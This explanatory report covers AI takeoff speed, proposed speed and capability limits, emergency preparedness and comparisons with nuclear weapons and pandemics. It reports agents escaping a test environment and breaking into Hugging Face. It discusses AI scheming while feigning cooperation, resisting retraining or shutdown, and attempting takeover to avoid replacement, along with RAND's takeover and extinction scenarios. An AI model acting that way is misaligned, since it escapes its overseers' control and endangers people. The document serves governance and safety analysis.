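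The example also assumes that someone can measure the pace. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so a regulator would have had trouble proving that the company had broken a limit of two. A limit on general capability could also miss a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill, such as designing viruses.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's objections

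OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable AI may become, regardless of how fast it advances. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also one of Chan's co-authors, asked AI companies to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

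Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, limits on how far AI may surpass people could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before each step. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen if one didn't.

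A limit on AI capabilities that stays in place until defences are ready has an advantage over a speed limit. If good monitoring tools took four years to develop, companies would stay below the capability limit for four years, whereas under a speed limit they could reach the dangerous level before the tools were finished. But nobody knows beforehand how long the wait would be, and a company losing money every month would be tempted to declare its safeguards good enough, so someone outside the company would have to decide whether they were.

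Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, developers record the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. If the probability were always one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. OpenAI's published figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

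Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would cover better algorithms that improve prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss as a measure for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss measures only the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the other main stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for such things as solving problems and writing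 working code.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on how low a model's loss may go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

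Kaplan also expects companies to find ways round the limit, for example by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. If a model gave the letter Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, and its developer could claim to be nowhere near the limit. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might disagree about whether a less obvious change to the training data was cheating.

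Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. In the earlier example, ten years' worth of progress would take about two years instead of one, so a defence that takes four years to build would still be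 two years late. The slowdown might be even smaller, because companies would put more effort into the training that the limit didn't cover.

Larsen and colleagues share this concern. They think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher with further training alone. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit barred them from using. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Thieves could also steal the unused algorithms. The jump might be smaller, though, because AI systems held below the limit would contribute less to research.

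Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the limit if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. The limit would gain some time, and companies could add stricter rules later. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on new pretraining algorithms.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve as much attention as the usual performance scores. These measures are more useful to defenders than loss, but much harder to measure accurately. Even METR could only guess how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI had caused.

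### Growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act

A voluntary limit binds only the companies that accept it, but the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This is close to the speed limit that Chan and colleagues suggest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article by the news site Transformer, the act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. So far it has one Republican backer.

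Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028. Chan and colleagues mention a tentative extrapolation in which AI could by then complete research projects that take people months. If progress became ten times faster, those 18 months would bring 15 years' worth of progress at the old pace. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules, so if Congress wants growth limits to be available during a takeoff, it has to pass them well before anyone can show that one is under way.

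### Rivals, competition law and delayed benefits

A company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a test environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders advanced at twice the old pace and a rival four months behind advanced at three times that pace, the rival would gain a month of progress at the old pace every month and could catch up within a year.

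A national law would deal with this problem inside one country, but foreign companies could carry on. Governments would need a way to check one another's data centres before they could rely on an international limit. Chan and colleagues recommend developing the tools for this now, so that negotiators have them if needed. They also warn that a country might threaten or attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead. This risk gives governments another reason to share information about incidents and early warning signs, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

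Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a better product may be breaking it. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert answers published by the US Chamber of Commerce, most contributors opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

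Companies could reduce the legal risk by setting their limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But the subscribers' lawsuit concerns public statements, so separate limits might not protect them. A limit required by law would be safer, since companies would not have to agree on anything with competitors.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. If a cure for a disease depended on ten years' worth of AI progress, the speed limit in the example would delay it by four years, and some patients would die in the meantime. The cure would still come five years sooner than at the old pace. The delay would matter less if something else, such as a shortage of laboratories, was already holding the cure back.

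Chan and colleagues accept that these costs are real, and they also worry that a government with the power to halt AI research could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favoured one. They think the danger may be less urgent than the worst cases suggest. AI might surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them at everything else, and new technologies would still need experiments and supply chains. Both would give society more time even if no one limited the pace of AI development.

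### Preparing for an emergency

The remaining recommendations would help governments respond faster. Chan and colleagues want officials to write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, and to learn how to use AI safely in their own work. They also want citizens and civil society to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Finally, they recommend funding medical defences against engineered diseases.

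Much of the benefit would come from making decisions early. The Washington–Moscow hotline took about ten weeks to set up, but the two governments did not agree to build it until 18 years after the first atomic bomb. Deciding in advance who could order a pause in AI research, and on what evidence, would avoid that kind of delay.

Nobody knows how AI progress will unfold, so a plan written in 2026 might not suit the AI of 2028. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND that tries to allow for this uncertainty. RAND advises the United States to keep its options open by funding three things now: technology to verify agreements, staff who understand how to regulate AI, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

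### Which problems can wait for better AI

Nobody can prepare for everything, and some early work would be wasted because later AI could do it better and more cheaply. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to superintelligent AI, assuming it has the aims its makers intended.

To convey the difficulty, they imagine the events of the past century happening in a single decade, while people still think and decide at their usual speed. The three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months. The Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, and American staff would still need nearly twelve of those hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages.

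A problem can wait if reliable AI help arrives before the problem does and people can still act on the advice. Some dangers come too soon to wait for that help. People can't rely on a superintelligent system's own assurance that it is trustworthy, so they need ways to check it beforehand. AI might also help someone design a dangerous virus before it can help others stop one.

Other problems have to be prevented well before they cause harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include the governance of space and the risk that a small group gains too much power. At present, no country can be sure that it would lead after an intelligence explosion, so each has some reason to accept rules that protect the losers. Once one country was clearly winning, it would have much less reason to accept them. A superintelligent adviser could draft an excellent treaty at that point, but the leading country might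 not want it.

People can also affect how soon they get useful help from AI. A government whose staff already use AI well, and know when to distrust it, could start asking it for advice months before one that still has to buy the systems and train its staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat better decision-making as part of the preparation.

Their reasoning suggests leaving design work to better AI and starting now on physical defences that take a long time to set up. Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took two days, so the design of future vaccines can probably wait for better AI, but factories, freezers and trial sites take months or years to set up whoever designs the vaccine. Finding flaws in software can partly wait too, but replacing old servers that no longer receive updates can't. Buterin's d/acc programme likewise favours equipment that people can start installing now, such as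 air filters.

Building defences early costs more if the danger comes late. If full automation takes until 2040, Erdil's median date, some equipment bought now will have worn out by then. Cleaner air would still have prevented much ordinary flu in the meantime, but drugs stockpiled against one virus might expire unused.

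## How AI differs from nuclear weapons and pandemics

No AI takeoff has happened, so advice on preparing for one is based largely on older dangers. The table compares nuclear weapons and COVID-19 with the evidence on AI.

| Case | Threshold | Speed | Lead time of defences | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | *k* = 1; Fermi's team crossed it in December 1942 | First bomb test 2 years 7 months later; 10 to 15 more years until a war could destroy civilisation | About 10 weeks for the hotline, 8 years for the treaty; most decisions came late | Two cities rebuilt with outside help; nobody has had to recover from a large nuclear war |
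| COVID-19 | *R* = 1; the virus started at 2 to 3 | Cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days | 11 months to the first authorised vaccine; 22 months until half the world had a dose | Societies kept working; about 1 person in 500 died in two years |
| Growth model of AI software | *r* = 1 once AI does all the research; central estimate 1.2 | Probably at least 3 years of progress in the first year | Outside the model | Outside the model |
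| AI companies in 2026 | Probably still ahead in mid-2026 | About twice the old pace at Anthropic | Unknown for methods of controlling AI | Failures so far have been small |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI does all of the coding by March 2027 | Superintelligence 9 months later | Longer than the time available | None, because the AI kills everyone |

The figures for AI are much less certain than those for the pile and the virus, and the only entry on recovery from an AI takeover comes from a work of fiction.

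### The same delay at three speeds

Suppose a defence against AI takes eleven months (about 0.92 years), as the first COVID-19 vaccine did. If AI progress were N times as fast as before, AI would make about 0.92 × N years of progress, measured at the old pace, before the defence was ready.

| Pace of AI progress | Progress during an eleven-month delay | Lead time needed to hold progress to 0.9 years' worth |
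|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 0.9 years' worth | 11 months |
| Twice the old pace | 1.8 years' worth | 5.5 months |
| Ten times the old pace | 9.2 years' worth | 33 days |

If AI advanced at ten times the old pace, then by the time engineers finished a safeguard designed for one generation of AI, the best systems would have made what used to be nine years of progress. For comparison, GPT-2 came out less than eight years ago.

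AI could also help people build defences faster, but it would have to cut the lead time to 33 days for defenders to keep up. That might be possible for some software fixes, although the PHP developers needed 71 days even with AI's help. It is hardly possible for a vaccine whose two doses are three weeks apart.

COVID-19 spread far faster than AI has ever improved, yet the vaccine designed in January 2020 still worked in December because the virus had changed little. Many people died because of the delay, but the danger grew with the number of people infected, which couldn't exceed the world's population. If cases had doubled every three days from a single infection, the virus would have reached everyone on Earth after 33 doublings, or about 100 days. In the nuclear case, a delay of eleven months sometimes hardly mattered. If the first missile-warning radar had opened in 1961 instead of 1960,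 the Soviet Union would still have had only a few long-range missiles.

The danger from a year's worth of AI progress depends on which abilities improve. One year's worth might be too much if it included the ability to design a pandemic virus, whereas nine years' worth mostly in mathematics might change little.

### Why a failure might be final

People have learned to manage most dangers by surviving them. Bostrom points out in *Existential Risks* that wars, droughts and epidemics have happened many times, and that trial and error shaped people's attitudes to them. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses "existential risk" for dangers that threaten humanity's entire future. Trial and error can't work against these dangers, because humanity would have no chance to apply what it learned from a failure.

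Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise calls for foresight, since existential risks allow no second chances. Ord counts extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that people can't escape as existential catastrophes. The dystopia matters for premise 4 because recovery includes staying in control, so billions of people could survive an AI takeover and still be unable to recover from it.

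Nuclear weapons don't improve their own design, viruses change only by blind evolution, and neither can plan a way around the people trying to stop them. Survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic are still in charge, and people have learned from smaller disasters, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did from SARS and MERS. An AI that was better than people at planning and had taken control might be able to block every attempt to repair the damage or apply what people had learned.

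*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides AI development into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. A reader comment under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the passage: "After, the artificial superintelligence must never try to kill us, because it would succeed." Developers can safely test only systems too weak to take over. Those systems might behave well because they are weak, so good results don't show how a stronger system would behave.

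The book's online supplement compares this to testing whether your co-worker Bob could be trusted as the country's dictator by letting him pretend to be dictator of a town. Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) adds an example from spaceflight. NASA's engineers couldn't visit the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. AI developers similarly expect to correct a faulty system by retraining it or shutting it down, but they would lose that ability if the fault let the system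 resist both.

None of this requires a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky compares AI to the German invasion of France in 1940. French generals had fortified much of the border but expected the Ardennes forest to hold up an attack for at least three days, and more probably a week. The Germans got through faster. The invasion was gradual in a sense, since battalions crossed the border one after another, but the French could not rebuild their defences between battalions.

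France eventually recovered because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were still fighting. Its defeat is therefore weaker evidence that a lost war is final. But the recovery depended on outside armies, and none would be left to help if an AI took control of the whole world.

### Nuclear war as a single attempt

This argument overstates the contrast with nuclear weapons. A large nuclear war could also be a failure that nobody gets to correct, if the survivors never rebuilt an industrial society. Ord describes how close one may have come on 27 October 1962. An American warship was dropping depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine's captain, who had no radio contact and thought war might have begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to launch it on any of the other three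 submarines sent to Cuba. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded all four, happened to be on board and refused.

If the torpedo had started a full-scale nuclear war, the lessons of Hiroshima would have helped people little in surviving it. People therefore already live with a danger, nuclear war, that they can't safely learn about by experiment.

Ord expects humanity to survive a nuclear war in most cases. According to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. The book puts the chance from AI at about one in ten. These are personal judgements. Each combines the chance of a disaster with the chance that humanity doesn't recover, so they can't show how much harder it would be to recover from an AI disaster.

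AI still differs in kind from nuclear weapons, because a hostile AI that had taken control from people might keep working against them. Warheads do not seek out the survivors of a nuclear war, and the soot eventually falls out of the atmosphere.

### Do small failures give enough warning?

AI has so far failed in ways that people could survive and study. In March 2026, David Krueger argued in *Rogue AI is already here* that AI was already acting outside human control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One lesson, that developers should isolate the networks they use to test agents, will probably hold for stronger systems too.

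Barak, a computer scientist, thinks such lessons will keep coming. Developers release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more work. An AI might start with an intern's tasks, then manage a team, and only much later run anything as important as a town. The worst failure could come without warning only if every earlier model hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow in size. He writes that if disaster still comes, people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

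Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders accept that there will be failures to learn from, but they doubt that developers will learn the right lessons. If developers catch a model scheming and train it until the scheming stops, the training may have removed the bad aim, or it may have left a model that doesn't scheme while it has no chance of winning. Either model would pass the same tests. The difference would show only when the model had a real opportunity to take over, and a failure then might leave no chance to try again.

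However, one reader replying to Barak pointed out that a weaker AI, with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, might try rather than wait if it expected its developers to replace it with a more capable system with different aims. A failed attempt would give people a clear warning, but they would still have to act on it.

Much of this dispute depends on how well safety methods carry over from weak AI systems to strong ones. Another reader observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky answers such arguments with the example of NASA's Mars Observer. Engineers understood the physics, could test the probe on the ground and had the experience of earlier missions, yet they lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked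 during eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

That example is good evidence that careful engineers can miss something important, and AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe. But plenty of probes have reached Mars on the first attempt, so the example can't show how likely a particular failure is. A Lawfare review of the book makes a similar criticism, listing three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

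### Cutting off chips, power and people

AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and maintenance, so people can fight it by turning off the power, which doesn't work on a virus. Even the superintelligence in *AI 2027* spends more than two years building robots and factories before it can manage without human workers. During that time people could in principle shut it down, if they noticed the danger. But an AI that understood its dependence on people would have good reason to seem cooperative until it no longer needed them.

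Companies can easily turn off one server, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many machines, so no single switch turns them off. Companies are experimenting with tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources those agents use. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the leading AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, published by Lieu's office.

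These measures would work best while a system was still in its developer's data centres. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers three options that the United States could try alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world.

One way to fight the AI would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the whole American mainland with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary building materials would protect much of the equipment indoors, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. People would also lose electricity and communications that they needed to fight the AI.

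Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services everywhere, and probably wouldn't work fully because the network has so many alternative routes. The third option is to release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but nobody knows whether this would work, and the second AI might also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He deliberately left out simpler local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which would have a better chance if people acted before the AI spread.

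The time needed to shut down AI internationally could determine whether the shutdown works. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the players received the clearest warning they could have hoped for and unplugged all the servers internationally. This took them a few months, and by then a superintelligence was hiding on a handful of computers elsewhere. Most of the players agreed that they had lost. The result reflects their assumptions, and a system that normally needs a data centre might not accomplish much on a few computers. But their estimate of a few months for an international shutdown seems reasonable, and perhaps optimistic.

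Planning could shorten that delay. In RAND crisis exercises about a robot insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand disruption, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Governments don't yet have a common way to analyse such incidents, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, and experts disagree about which warning signs should trigger a response.

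### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to.

Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

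The team found disease harder to dismiss as a route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But an AI could perhaps combine several pathogens to kill almost everyone they reached, though it would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and did not rule it out.

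The team also considered deliberate heating of the planet. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of certain powerful greenhouse gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, although they weren't sure what AI would contribute. An AI would also have to hide an enormous industrial operation.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* reports that the RAND team found an AI would need four things in any of the scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Today's AI clearly lacks the last, so if a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would almost certainly shut down.

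This is strong evidence that a clever program could not easily kill everyone with the tools available now. It is weaker evidence about an AI that had spent years acquiring robots and factories, which would meet the requirement that today's systems fail. The team also mostly examined the methods separately. They acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons on places that a disease had missed, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

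The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected that RAND had set the wrong test. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control by similar means could cause human extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

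The comparison leaves a lot out, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. An AI would first need to pose an equal threat, and one reader complained that the Observatory gave no concrete example of how it would do so. The objection is still right that RAND tested for extinction, which is a much stricter standard than the failure of recovery in premise 4.

Losing control of AI need not lead to extinction. Vermeer defines loss of control as any case in which an AI operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Many such incidents would be small, and people would end them by switching something off. Even an AI that took over permanently might have no reason to kill anyone. People could live quite well but have no means of changing the system that governed them, which is why Ord's three outcomes include a dystopia as well as extinction.

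### Less time and less recovery

The case for treating AI differently from earlier dangers combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that AI will leave less time to build defences, and the second is that people will be less able to recover if those defences fail.

If AI progress reached ten times its old pace but every system did what its users told it to, criminals could use each new model to attack hospitals and banks long before anyone finished securing them. The damage might be terrible, but people would still run governments, power stations and AI companies, and could repair much of it afterwards.

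People could also lose control to AI over decades. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one contributor, who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects that this could happen either quickly, through a rogue system, or more slowly. In a slow version, companies and governments might hand over one job after another because AI did each of them better and more cheaply, and no conflict would be needed. By the time people wanted to take back the decisions, they might have neither the skills nor the bargaining power to do so, despite having had plenty of time to build defences.

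The evidence for the two claims is also separate. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is evidence about how much time is left, and would remain so even if every AI failure were repairable. RAND's findings about survivors concern recovery, and would be the same if AI took a century to improve. A speed limit could therefore give engineers years to finish a defence without making a takeover any easier to reverse, while keeping power stations under manual control would help people recover however fast AI improved.

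Barak hopes to learn from each model in turn, but a faster takeoff would leave less time to study each one before the next arrives. If a new generation came once a year at the old pace, then at ten times that pace researchers would have about five weeks to find out what was wrong with a model, fix it and check that the fix worked.
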